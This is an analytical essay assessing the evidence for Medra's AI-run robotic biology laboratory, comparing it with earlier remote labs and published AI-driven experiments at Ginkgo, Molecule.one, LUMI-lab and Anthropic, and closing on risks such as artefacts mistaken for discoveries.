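Suppose a robot runs the antibody test on Monday and again on Thursday from the same instructions. On Monday the antibody stays on the plate for 30 minutes at 21 °C, and the signal is 1,000. On Thursday the plate washer is busy, so the antibody stays on for 55 minutes, the room has warmed to 24 °C, and the signal is 1,400. If the system saved only the protocol, the two runs would look identical and the difference would seem random. A record of the actual times and temperatures would reveal two possible causes, but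 not which one was responsible, because both changed at once. Separating their effects would take four runs, one for each combination of time and temperature, preferably with repeats.

The record should also show where each value came from. If the protocol specified the 1:100 dilution but the software guessed the mixing speed, a later agent needs to know that, because it makes sense to check the speed first if the test fails.

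Bartley and colleagues wanted LabOP to store the time of each run, the people and equipment involved, and how versions of a protocol relate to each other. The relationship between versions matters for a system that revises its own instructions. If the software changes the mixing speed and the incubation time in the same revision and the signal improves, the result won't show which change to keep.

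Some problems have causes outside the instructions. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups, gradual drift and unnoticed failures among the problems that make real biological experiments differ from their plans. Medra's logs of images and robot movements are unlikely to show, for example, that one run used a different batch of antibody, unless someone scans the label or enters the batch number in a laboratory notebook that the software can read.

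## What evidence is there for Medra's claims?

Web searches found no paper, preprint or dataset from Medra or its customers with results from Medra's robots or software, including in the months since the June 2026 launch. The public evidence consists of a journalist's visit, a few customers' endorsements, and statements from Medra, an investor and a supplier.

The strongest evidence is the visit by Core Memory's journalist, who watched about a hundred arms at work. This leaves little doubt that ML001 exists and that its robots can operate laboratory instruments, but a visitor can't judge the quality of the data by watching the arms. Lee is the source for the article's most impressive result, the antibody test that recovered after a vortexing step. The journalist was also cautious about the company's prospects, writing that AI scientists and lab automation "have been overpromised for two decades"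 and calling ML001 "a worthy attempt".

Other sources support some of the basic facts Medra states, such as the size of its building and the money it has raised. Its claims about performance have much less support. In September 2025, for instance, Medra wrote that its system "converges on optimal protocols faster than ever before", but did not say which protocols, how fast, or compared with what.

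The investor and the supplier both gain if Medra does well. Armaan Ali, who heads the investment firm Human Capital, said in Medra's December 2025 funding announcement that the approach could create treatments "with a higher chance of clinical success", but he gave no data. The investment may be better evidence than the quotation, since firms that put in $52 million have probably seen private results, though they may also have been betting on the founder or the market. Giguère's post for Robotiq is a good source on which gripper Medra bought, but it is weak evidence of how well the laboratory works.

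### Case studies and named customers

In its September 2025 release, Medra announced case studies with two partners, Addition Therapeutics and "Lila". It gave no numbers and did not describe the task in either case or what it compared its robots with. The case studies do not appear in web searches, so outsiders cannot judge them. The release identifies the second partner only as "Lila". This could be Lila Sciences, which would make one of Medra's main competitors an early customer.

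Three customers have endorsed Medra by name. Addition, which develops gene therapies made entirely of RNA, came out of stealth in December 2025, according to *Addition launches with an all-RNA, lipid nanoparticle-based gene therapy* (Orelli, 2025). Medra's home page quotes Addition's chief scientific officer, Francine Gregoire, calling Medra's system one of the most versatile high-throughput systems Gregoire has seen. Henry Lee, the chief executive of Cultivarium, a nonprofit that develops tools for working with little-studied microbes, calls existing automation "inflexible and brittle" and Medra's platform "a game changer". The third endorsement, from a Genentech press release, describes the collaboration's aim of linking data, AI and physical lab work.

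Addition and Cultivarium both praise flexibility, which is Medra's main selling point, and scientists who have used a system can judge that well. But Medra chose the quotations, and none of them covers accuracy, cost or the number of experiments completed. They also predate the AI Experimentalist, since the copy of the page they appear on advertises a conference on 22 April 2026. No customer has publicly described using that software.

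The same page lists ready-made protocols, from a five-step RNA transfection (getting RNA into cells) to a 15-step analysis of gene expression. The list shows the range of work Medra wants to attract, but not how often its robots have run each protocol or how often those runs succeeded.

SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that some of the world's top biopharmaceutical companies had used Medra's systems, and named Addition, Genentech and Cultivarium. Of these, only Genentech fits the description. Addition did not come out of stealth until six days later, and Cultivarium is not a drug company.

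### Where the accounts conflict

The public accounts disagree about how far customers' work had progressed.

| Date | Source | Stage of the work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Medra | Working with some of the largest biotechnology and drug companies |
| 11 December 2025 | Bloomberg Law | Agreement with Genentech "recently signed" |
| 11 December 2025 | SiliconANGLE | Systems still under development, but Genentech and others had already used them |
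| 15 December 2025 | HLTH | Medra "will integrate" with Genentech's systems |
| April 2026, at the opening | Core Memory | Five unnamed customers had experiments scheduled at ML001 |
| 28 April 2026 | Giguère | ML001 "in production with partners including Genentech" |
| June 2026 | Medra | "Select closed-beta projects" live at ML001 |

Some of these statements are compatible. Genentech may have tried the robots before it signed the agreement, and Medra could run routine jobs for established customers while it tests a new product with a small selected group.

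Giguère's statement is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If Genentech had been using ML001 for regular production in April, Medra would have had good reason to mention it at the June launch, yet the release doesn't name Genentech. Lee has also called DARPA the lab's first publicly announced collaborator. Genentech had announced its collaboration with Medra months earlier, so Lee's description makes sense only if that agreement didn't publicly cover ML001. The work could be taking place on Genentech's own premises, for example. Genentech's agreement with Medra is well documented, but only a supplier has said that Genentech uses ML001.

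The range of work at ML001 is also uncertain. Core Memory describes a hundred arms "running antibody binding" at the opening, one kind of assay. A week later, Giguère listed antibody discovery, protein engineering, gene editing and cell biology as existing applications. In June, Medra used the vaguer phrase "running and developing" for the same four fields, so the lab may have had one assay in regular use and others at an earlier stage.

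### What happened to earlier remote labs

Transcriptic, founded in 2012, offered experiments in a remote robotic laboratory before Medra did. Customers specified an experiment through a web interface, and robots ran it with some human help. When Transcriptic launched its programmable platform, it promised researchers "a 10-fold productivity advantage". The founder of its rival Emerald Cloud Lab told The Guardian that the lab's most experienced users "do the work of 10 scientists in a traditional lab". According to STVP's *The potential of robotics* (2024), Lee said in a Stanford talk in November 2023 that robots can "10x the experimental throughput". Lee asked the audience to imagine 10 or even 20 Medra robots at every biotechnology and drug company, and ended all of Medra's pilots the following year.

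Transcriptic had support similar to Medra's. It raised $13.4 million in November 2016 and shared a DARPA award with Ginkgo in April 2018, according to Strateos' *News and Media*. In February 2016, about four years after its founding, it publicised a study of how reproducible its laboratory's data were. Medra, now about the same age, has no equivalent study.

Transcriptic later merged with another company to become Strateos. In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would focus on designing automated labs at customers' own sites. It said drug companies wanted this and that it had completed multimillion-dollar design programmes with two of the 20 largest. It had also reorganised its staff. However, companies have good reason to present a retreat as a response to demand, and *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* reports that Strateos folded the same year.

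Emerald has survived, and the essay puts its staff at a steady 170 or so over the two years to February 2026. Carnegie Mellon University agreed to pay for a $40 million laboratory built with Emerald, which was to have about 200 types of machine and be finished by summer 2022 (Castellanos, 2021). But Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices* reports that Emerald planned to cut 30 jobs and move some operations to Austin. Emerald blamed a shortage of suitable buildings in the Bay Area and encouraged the affected staff to apply for jobs in Texas. Remote labs can therefore stay in business, but neither company has made them the normal way to do biology.

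The reasons for Transcriptic's difficulties matter for Medra. Poor robots are probably not the explanation, because automation engineers told Abhishaike Mahajan, who wrote the essay, that the machines of that time were not very different from today's. A former user said customers had to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to the laboratory, pay to have it moved into the right tubes, and design the rest of the procedure themselves, by which point they might as well have done the experiment. Another user found it hard to tell whether a problem came from a mistake in the protocol or a fault at Transcriptic.

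The investor Shelby Newsad's explanation is that these laboratories tried to do everything and made no single task easy enough. The essay contrasts them with Plasmidsaurus, which began with one service, sequencing plasmids (small rings of DNA). Customers post a tube and get the sequence back. The company came to dominate that market, then added other services one at a time.

Medra has chosen the general approach, so it has to show that its software removes the work that put off Transcriptic's users. An agent that prompts users for details about supplies and set-up could prevent some of the problems, and the robots' log should make it easier to tell a bad protocol from a mechanical fault. Customers would still have to ship samples to San Francisco or install a Physical AI Lab on their own premises. Strateos turned to this market for on-site labs.

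### Is most lab work worth automating?

For rare procedures, setting up a robot can cost more than the labour it saves. In R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory-software company Benchling, says that roughly a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate in-house, another third make sense to send to a contract laboratory, and the rest are one-off work that may never repay the cost of automating it. Carroll did work of this last kind as a doctoral student, freezing samples under high pressure for an electron microscope, measuring fabric dyes with a fluorimeter and once cracking a coconut.

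The first third can bring large savings. R&D World reports that a group at the drug company Merck became ten times as efficient at testing patient samples from vaccine trials after rebuilding the work around automated workflows on Benchling's platform. The system supported more than 1.1 million samples. That gain came from repeating well-defined tests, whereas Medra is aiming at work that keeps changing.

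Another objection is that scientists lose most of their time away from the bench. A wet-lab manager who commented on Mahajan's essay attributed success in the lab to 80% preparation, 15% documentation and 5% execution. The manager had recently set up an AI agent to write protocols and keep the lab journal, and reported getting two to three times as much done each week without new robots. This is one person's impression after two weeks, but it supports Medra's case for AI software and weakens its case for robots. If planning and diagnosis are the slow parts, software like the AI Experimentalist could be valuable, but a customer might get most of the benefit from an agent that hands its plans to a technician. Benchling already sells a similar product, whose AI designs the method, waits while a person does the experiment, and continues when the data come back.

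In a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, only 1% of life-science professionals said that AI was providing value in the wet lab, while 54% saw benefits in regulatory submissions and reporting, according to R&D World. The low wet-lab figure could mean that the market is still open for Medra, or that the problem is harder than Medra expects.

### Would faster testing produce more medicines?

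Lee told Core Memory that people already have the ability to cure cancer and Alzheimer's, and that "we just don't have the throughput". But in a 2022 article that Mahajan discusses, Jack Scannell, who studies productivity in drug research, and his co-authors argued that the number of drug candidates a company tests matters less than how well its tests predict what will work in patients. They measure this as a correlation, from 0 for a test with no predictive value to 1 for a test that predicts perfectly. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can do more for a company's success rate than testing ten or a hundred times as many candidates.

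A simple model shows why. Suppose that candidates' real value to patients and their test scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. If a company tests 1,000 candidates and picks the top scorer, its pick will on average be 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 raises this to 1.93. Testing only 1,000, but with a test whose correlation is 0.6, gives 1.94, slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates with the original test.

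Scannell gives a more striking example from history. In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on live mice infected with *Streptococcus* and discovered the first sulfonamide antibiotics. Seven decades later, the drug company GSK ran 67 automated screens, each testing up to 500,000 compounds against isolated bacterial proteins, and found nothing worth taking into clinical trials. The mouse tests were slow but much better at predicting what happens in an infected body.

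This is a problem for Medra, because software that fixes a binding test improves its signal but doesn't strengthen the link between binding and health. However, *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* points to a way cheap automated experiments could help. Companies could run drugs with known clinical outcomes through their assays to find out which assays predict those outcomes. Hardly anyone does this now, because it is expensive and tedious and leads to neither a paper nor a patent. Medra has the right kind of equipment but hasn't announced any such work.

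Even good predictions would not remove the cost of clinical trials. Another reader of the essay illustrated this with invented figures of $200 million for the laboratory research behind a new antibiotic and $2 billion for its trials. If automation cut the research to $50 million and the trials cost the same, the total would fall by only about 7%. Choosing better candidates could save far more by avoiding failed trials, but that depends on how well the assays predict.

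### Medra's reply

Medra responds to the record of earlier companies by saying that its robots can switch between tasks, unlike the standardised boxes it abandoned in 2024. If that makes set-up cheap enough, many more protocols become worth automating.

Medra also has paying customers. According to Core Memory, the first signed a six-figure contract when Lee was the only employee, based on a PowerPoint presentation and photographs of a borrowed robot arm. The contract is good evidence that the customer badly wanted the product, but it can't show that the product worked, because it didn't exist yet. Renewals would be more informative, because those customers would have seen results before paying again. Medra has not published its revenue or said how many customers have renewed.

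The third part of the reply is that software and process knowledge carry over between protocols, so each job should make later ones easier. Most customers still ask for something Medra has never done, so most jobs begin with new set-up work. If the knowledge carries over, the time from request to first run should fall as Medra completes more jobs. The company could use its own records to chart this but hasn't done so yet.

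Mahajan's essay is partly favourable to this approach. Mahajan groups Medra with the companies that want to make existing robots more intelligent, and predicts that all successful lab-automation companies will eventually run remote laboratories, as Medra began to do two months later. The essay isn't fully independent support, because Mahajan consulted Lee and was prompted to finish it by the visit to Medra's office. But Mahajan also spoke to the founder of Transcriptic and the heads of Emerald and Ginkgo.

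### Measurements that would test the claims

The cost per usable data point is the total cost of a job, including set-up, staff time and failed runs, divided by the number of results that pass quality checks. Suppose a job costs $16,000 and fills ten plates, each with 320 samples as well as controls. If every plate passes, each result costs $5. If four plates fail their controls, only 1,920 results are usable, and each costs $8.33. A company that divided the total cost by all samples, including those on failed plates, would report $5 in both cases.

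The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* reports that Strateos once quoted prices of more than $500,000 for screening over 500,000 molecules, or very roughly a dollar a molecule. Medra's varied jobs would probably cost more per result than a screen that repeats one test half a million times. A fairer comparison would be with the cost of having a customer's own staff or a contract laboratory do the same small job.

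To measure repeatability, Medra could run the same samples through an unchanged protocol on different days and with different robot arms. If five runs gave signals of 950, 980, 1,000, 1,020 and 1,050, the standard deviation would be about 38, or 3.8% of the average. Skilled staff should also run the same samples, because a robot can repeat a mistake consistently. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Tech Notes* describes a comparison of this kind, in which robots carried out 384 separate transfections of human cells. The results were on par with those from the earlier manual protocol and took 80% less hands-on time. Ginkgo was testing its own product, but a potential customer still learns more from those figures than from anything Medra has released.

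The number of human interventions per run would show how autonomous ML001 is. The count should include remote fixes, since a scientist who restarts a robot from home is still part of the process. Sisson's headline about graduate students fixing experiments from bed suggests that such fixes are common elsewhere. At an average of one intervention for every two runs, a laboratory with 100 runs a day would need 50 interventions a day. If the problems occurred at random, only about 61% of runs would finish without intervention. Loading supplies should be counted separately, because it is predictable work that someone can do during the day.

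The most important test for the AI Experimentalist is how long it takes to produce a working assay. Medra could take ten assays that neither its software nor its staff had seen, and give each one to three teams: the software with the robots, skilled scientists with the same robots, and skilled scientists working by hand. The second team is needed to show whether any difference comes from the software or the robots. An independent laboratory should define a working assay in advance and check the results on new samples.

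Ten assays would be enough to reveal a large advantage. If the software and the scientists using the same robots were equally good, the software would finish first in at least eight of the ten by chance about 5% of the time, and in at least nine about 1% of the time. Medra would also have to report every assay the software failed to get working, including those it gave up on.

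## What have other laboratories run by AI achieved?

Medra has published no results, but several other groups have, and their experiments are the best available guide to what a system like Medra's could do. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo to make a protein more cheaply, and with the chemistry company Molecule.one to improve a chemical reaction. Researchers in Toronto searched for molecules that carry RNA into cells. Anthropic had its Claude models design proteins, which outside laboratories then tested.

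### A cheaper recipe for a glowing protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing cells. Researchers break open bacteria and keep the lysate, the fluid that contains the protein-making machinery. They then add DNA for the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and an energy source. The ingredients affect each other, so the best recipe is hard to find.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gave GPT-5 one goal, to lower the cost per gram of superfolder GFP, a protein that glows green. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each batch. Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed the recipes, left them for about 20 hours and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In the first round, GPT-5 had only its own knowledge to use. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI,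 said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that both OpenAI and Ginkgo were somewhat surprised to get any protein at all.

The robots tested 29,527 recipes in the six main rounds and about 36,000 in the whole project, which took six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. The yield also rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

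People did much of the work behind this result. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also fixed a serious problem in the first round, when copies of the same recipe gave very different yields, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average on some plates. GPT-5's notes included criticism of this variation. The staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical standard deviation fell to 17% of the average.

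Without that repair, GPT-5 would have had trouble learning anything. The robots made four copies of each recipe, so at 40% variation the measured difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 28%, as large as the final gain in yield. At 17% variation, it is about 12%.

After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA template and prepared a better lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed data from the robots and a preprint describing Jewett's recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but because all these changes came at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients in Jewett's recipe before it was given the preprint, so it wasn't simply copying.

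The cost figures also make it harder to credit GPT-5 with the savings. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe. Ginkgo's workflow used 25% lysate instead of 30% and about 40% less DNA. These amounts were the same in every well, so GPT-5 didn't choose them. The published figures imply that the cost per litre fell by about $390, of which about $330 came from lysate and DNA. GPT-5's main contribution was probably to find mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA, with some help from the better lysate.

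Smith and colleagues took the $698 baseline from the Stanford paper instead of running Jewett's recipe at Ginkgo, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the laboratories. The $422 figure also comes from reactions that people ran by hand in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe yielded 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the estimated 0.25 for Jewett's. Another of GPT-5's recipes yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, though its results varied widely. It also cost only $430 a gram in tubes, so a laboratory that relies on robots would probably prefer it.

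Only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds had fundamental design flaws. In one, Jiao told Scientific American, GPT-5 included so many reagents that it specified a negative volume of water. The technicians ran the plate anyway, with slightly too much liquid in each well. In the other, a unit conversion error removed all the ingredients GPT-5 had chosen except two sugars. This low error rate applies only to designs that had passed an automatic check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

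The team also tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard test clearly showed six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the reliance on one protein and one cell-free system as a limitation.

### An unexpected additive

The experiment with Molecule.one had a more open goal. It concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, which many medicines contain. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, which chemists use to make some cancer drugs and antimicrobials. OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which runs a robotic laboratory.

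The companies give different accounts of how much freedom the AI had. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* claims that the AI "picked the research area". According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the goal was to improve one of several important types of reaction. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited account of the model's reasoning, says that chemists prompted GPT-5.4 to consider whether a particular strategy could improve a particular reaction. GPT-5.4 began with greener solvents for Chan–Lam coupling, then moved to sulfonamides because other chemists had already covered much of its first idea. The chemists then told it to keep the sulfonamides but explore different reaction conditions. GPT-5.4 therefore found its own problem within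 a reaction that people had named.

The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four of the highest-ranked for testing. The most promising proposal was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. GPT-5.4 did not predict much benefit from TEMPO and included it as "an uncertain mechanistic probe", meaning a way to learn how the reaction works. Stan Jastrzębski, Molecule.one's project leader, says in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority if the laboratory could have run only a few experiments.

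In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report how the robots tested the idea. The robots paired each of 12 sulfonamides with each of 8 boronic acids, the other starting material, making 96 pairs. They ran every pair under 53 sets of conditions in the first round and 52 in the second, a total of 10,080 reactions. A chemist running three reactions a day would need more than nine years to do the same.

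Of the ten oxidants in the first round, only TEMPO clearly raised the average yield. Most of the others lowered it, largely by breaking down the boronic acids. The second round adjusted the amounts of TEMPO and copper catalyst, among other conditions. The average estimated yield was 25.2% with the best combination and 16.6% without an oxidant. The share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, though most reactions still gave low yields. The comparison with oxidant-free reactions isolates the effect of TEMPO well, but it doesn't show that the new method beats every published alternative.

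People corrected some of the experimental plans, prepared reagents and helped with basic laboratory work. Their largest correction was to avoid a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. Chemists then repeated the comparison by hand on a larger scale for 14 pairs. TEMPO raised the yield for 11 pairs and more than doubled it for eight. The chemists had picked the first four pairs partly because they did well with TEMPO in the robotic tests, which made a good result more likely. But nine of the ten boronic acids in the other tests were new to the project, and TEMPO still helped in eight of the ten.

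Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, and their assessments supported OpenAI's view that the result was novel. As of the June 2026 announcement, no independent laboratory had reproduced the result. OpenAI also reported that Maria's experiments confirmed two of the other three proposals and disproved the third, though the analysis was still under way.

### Lipids that carry RNA into cells

RNA medicines need a carrier, because RNA is fragile and has to get inside cells to work. Drug companies often use lipid nanoparticles, tiny particles made of fatty molecules. LUMI-lab, an automated laboratory in Toronto, used a specialised chemistry model, rather than a general-purpose language model, to search for better lipids.

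Few data exist on which lipids deliver RNA well, so the researchers first trained the model on more than 28 million molecular structures to teach it general chemical patterns, according to *Drug Discovery with AI and Robotics*, an announcement by UHN, the Toronto hospital network behind the work. The model then chose lipids for the robots to make and test. Over ten cycles, the system tested more than 1,700 formulations, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. That is about a twentieth of the number of recipes in the Ginkgo project. The earlier training may have reduced the number of tests needed, but the two problems are too different for a fair comparison.

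LUMI-lab was used to find lipids that get more RNA into human lung cells. Lipids with bromine atoms in their tails worked better than others, although nobody had previously linked them to RNA delivery, according to the University of Toronto's *Self-driving LUMI-lab system combines AI and robotics*. The best one, LUMI-6, also delivered gene-editing tools. *Cell 2026 LUMI-lab*, landau1994's (2026) reading notes on the paper, gives an editing rate of 20.3% in mouse lung cells. This strengthens the result, because the lipid also did well in a test other than the one used to choose it.

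UHN does not say how much work people did by hand or which lipids the researchers compared with LUMI-6. Four of the researchers have applied for a patent on LUMI-lab, including its model and lipids, so they have a financial interest in the result.

Lila Sciences has announced discoveries in even more fields, but with much less evidence. In June 2026, it listed new catalysts, proteins that bind to targets, and RNA sequences for CAR-T therapies, in which doctors alter a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. It gave no figures, baselines or papers for any of them, so readers can't compare these claims with the other results.

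### Protein designs tested by outside laboratories

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two of Anthropic's Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 16 target proteins. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran open-source design programs, improved the candidates on a computer and ranked the best 30 for each target. People chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words explaining how an expert runs such a project. They gave Claude up to $50,000 of computing for each multi-target session, but no further scientific guidance.

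Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Neither knew which model had designed a protein or how highly Claude had ranked it. On the 15 targets with usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of those targets.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10–15% as the typical success rate, based on a public database. That is a loose baseline, because some targets are much harder than others. The target RBX1 allows a closer comparison. Of 245 newly designed proteins from an open competition, 9 bound to it, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs. Claude's best design also bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition winner, which the laboratory remade and measured on the same plate. None of Claude's 90 designs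 for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein, had confirmed binding.

Claude submitted its designs once and never used the laboratories' results to improve them, so this experiment, unlike the others, was not a closed loop. The study is good evidence that a general-purpose model can plan and carry out weeks of specialist computer work, but it did not test whether Claude can learn from a failed experiment.

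### Open goals, human work and repeated results

| Experiment | How open the goal was | Physical work by people | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Lower one cost for one protein | Prepared and loaded materials, reduced the noise, improved the lysate, ran the final tube tests | Further tests within the project; no outside repeat reported |
| OpenAI and Molecule.one | Improve a named reaction; the AI chose the compounds and the additive | Prepared materials, helped in the laboratory, ran 14 comparisons by hand | Repeated by the project's own chemists |
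| LUMI-lab | Deliver more RNA into lung cells | Not described by UHN | Best lipid also worked in mouse cells; no outside repeat reported |
| Anthropic | Bind to each of 16 chosen proteins | Contract laboratories did all of it | Two laboratories measured most of the designs independently |

The Molecule.one project had the most open goal and needed the most human judgement about what to try. GPT-5 could work through six rounds at Ginkgo with little scientific direction because the cost per gram always showed which recipe was better. Ranking thousands of research ideas is much less clear-cut, and OpenAI left the final choice to chemists.

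Anthropic's study has the strongest outside check. Twist measured 1,260 of the 1,320 designs with a different method from Adaptyv's, and neither laboratory saw the other's data. This protects against an error in one laboratory's assay, but it doesn't show that another team using the same prompt would get equally good designs.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* counts nine AI systems that carry out discovery in a closed loop. Only one, CAMEO, has external validation from physical experiments. It is a materials-science system from 2020 that did not use a large language model.

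### Why a new assay is harder than a better recipe

Ginkgo's team included known amounts of purified green protein on each plate so it could convert brightness into grams per litre. These controls also showed that the measurement was working, so even a recipe that made no protein gave GPT-5 useful information.

A researcher developing an assay doesn't yet have such a measurement. Software that maximised only the signal could skip the washes and make every well light up, so it would have to maximise the gap between the positive and negative controls. But a new target may have no known binder to use as the positive control.

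In the Anthropic study, specialists had these problems too. Adaptyv could not produce the positive controls for one target, TrkA, and ran the plate for another, latent GDF-8, without any controls. The sixteenth target, mature GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to the sensors at both laboratories, so neither could tell which of Claude's 120 designs bound to it. Better designs would not have helped, because someone first had to develop the assay by finding conditions in which the target stayed in solution.

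*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes a related distinction between two obstacles to AI discovery. The first is that a reliable test exists but is slow or expensive, and the second is that the available test can't yet show the full value of a new idea. Improving Ginkgo's recipe involved only the first. Assay development partly resembles the second, because the researcher has to judge the measurement as well as the thing being measured.

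Even a reliable biological test gives an AI much less to learn from than a mathematical one. Zitnik and four co-authors argue that AI scientists will have to reason over days or months, using feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. The Ginkgo project is a fairly mild example. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the data and design new experiments, but each reaction took about 20 hours. The results were also only partly informative, because a recipe that made plenty of green protein did not always work for other proteins.

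Zitnik and co-authors propose that scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Medra wants its software to make more of the decisions, so how well it responds to evidence would matter more. Buntz describes an April 2026 preprint on more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence they had already gathered in 68% of cases and rarely changed their conclusions when the data contradicted them.

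*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) reports a more encouraging example. Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold and bind to a target. Agents designed about 1,000 DNA sequences in each round and received laboratory results for all of them. When the researchers tested the sequences against several targets, many were not selective. The agents traced the problem to certain patterns that bound too readily, switched to other types of structure, and restored selectivity.

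This is close to what Lee says Medra's software did for a customer's antibody test, because the agents diagnosed a failure and changed course. But they were correcting the molecules, after a working assay revealed the problem.

### ARIA's paired challenges

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding projects that should provide better evidence about failure, because each has to attempt one challenge that its system should be able to solve and one where it is likely to struggle. ARIA's *AI Scientist* lists 12 of these projects, which share £6 million over nine months. Their subjects include Alzheimer's disease, cancer vaccines, batteries and materials for displays.

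A company that chooses its own demonstration will pick a task that suits its system, so the second challenge makes it easier to see where the system stops working. For a laboratory like Medra's, the easy task might be improving an established binding test, and the hard one developing a test for a protein that clumps. ARIA wants to know whether AI scientists can recover when experiments fail.

Lila leads one of the projects. Cultivarium, one of Medra's named customers, leads another, on an AI system that improves ways of delivering DNA. ARIA does not say whether Cultivarium will use Medra's robots. It lists all 12 projects as active and gives no results yet.

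### What carries over to Medra

Medra's software is not tied to a particular AI model, so it could use the models from these experiments or newer ones. It is therefore plausible that the AI Experimentalist can design sensible experiments, interpret the results and improve a working assay over several rounds. The experiments with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both support this, and GPT-5 was already more than a year old by late 2026.

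These laboratories offer less evidence that AI can do the protocol translation DARPA is funding. Smith and colleagues did not give GPT-5 this task because they wanted it to explore the biology instead of debugging protocols. Maria did translate research plans into detailed instructions, but people corrected some of the plans. The laboratory also specialises in running large numbers of very small chemical reactions, whereas Medra wants to handle many kinds of experiment.

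Medra's customers may also be unable to supply enough material for experiments on this scale. Suppose a customer sends 100 µL of an antibody, and the assay uses 50 µL of a 1:100 dilution in each well. That is enough for 200 wells, while each round at Molecule.one had about 5,000 reactions. With so few tests, the software would have to be more selective and might never try an unlikely idea such as TEMPO.

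None of these experiments tested general-purpose robot arms like Medra's, either. Ginkgo, for example, used its carts. Customers can also buy routine binding tests from a specialist such as Adaptyv, which already sells an automated, quality-controlled service. Anthropic used that service without needing its own robotic laboratory.

Medra would have more to offer when the standard service fails, as it did with mature GDF-8. That target would make a good public test of the AI Experimentalist because Anthropic has released the 120 designs and two experienced laboratories have already failed to get a usable measurement. If Medra's software found conditions that worked, with good controls, Adaptyv or Twist could check the result under the same conditions.

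## What are the risks of letting an AI run a biology lab?

When copies of the same recipe gave different yields at Ginkgo, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and fixed the problem. Medra wants experiments to run with minimal human intervention, so its laboratory needs other ways to catch such faults. Its software could also accept a wrong result, its robots could cause an accident, or a customer could try to use the laboratory to do harm.

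### Wrong results that look like discoveries

An artefact is a result that comes from the method rather than from the thing under study, such as extra signal from proteins that clumped during vortexing. If the software that proposed the vortexing also judges the outcome, it may treat that signal as proof that vortexing worked and plan the next experiment on the assumption that the antibody binds.

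Trying many changes makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose the software tests 20 changes to a protocol, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of looking good because of random variation. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the software repeats every apparent success on fresh samples, the chance that at least one useless change passes both tests falls to about 5%.

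Repeating an experiment doesn't expose an artefact that appears every time, such as clumping, but negative controls often do, because they would show the same false signal. Blinded samples test the software's judgement as well as the chemistry. A scientist could hide ten antibodies known not to bind among the customer's fifty, under code numbers. If the software wrongly accepts 10% of non-binders, it has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of the ten. With 30 hidden samples, the chance would be 96%. The scientist would have to keep the key to the code out of every file the software can read.

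A badly calibrated plate reader or a faulty batch of protein can cause errors throughout a laboratory. Only another laboratory, with its own equipment and materials, is likely to notice them.

The best-documented case is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and bake powders to make new inorganic materials. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. In 2023, the lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

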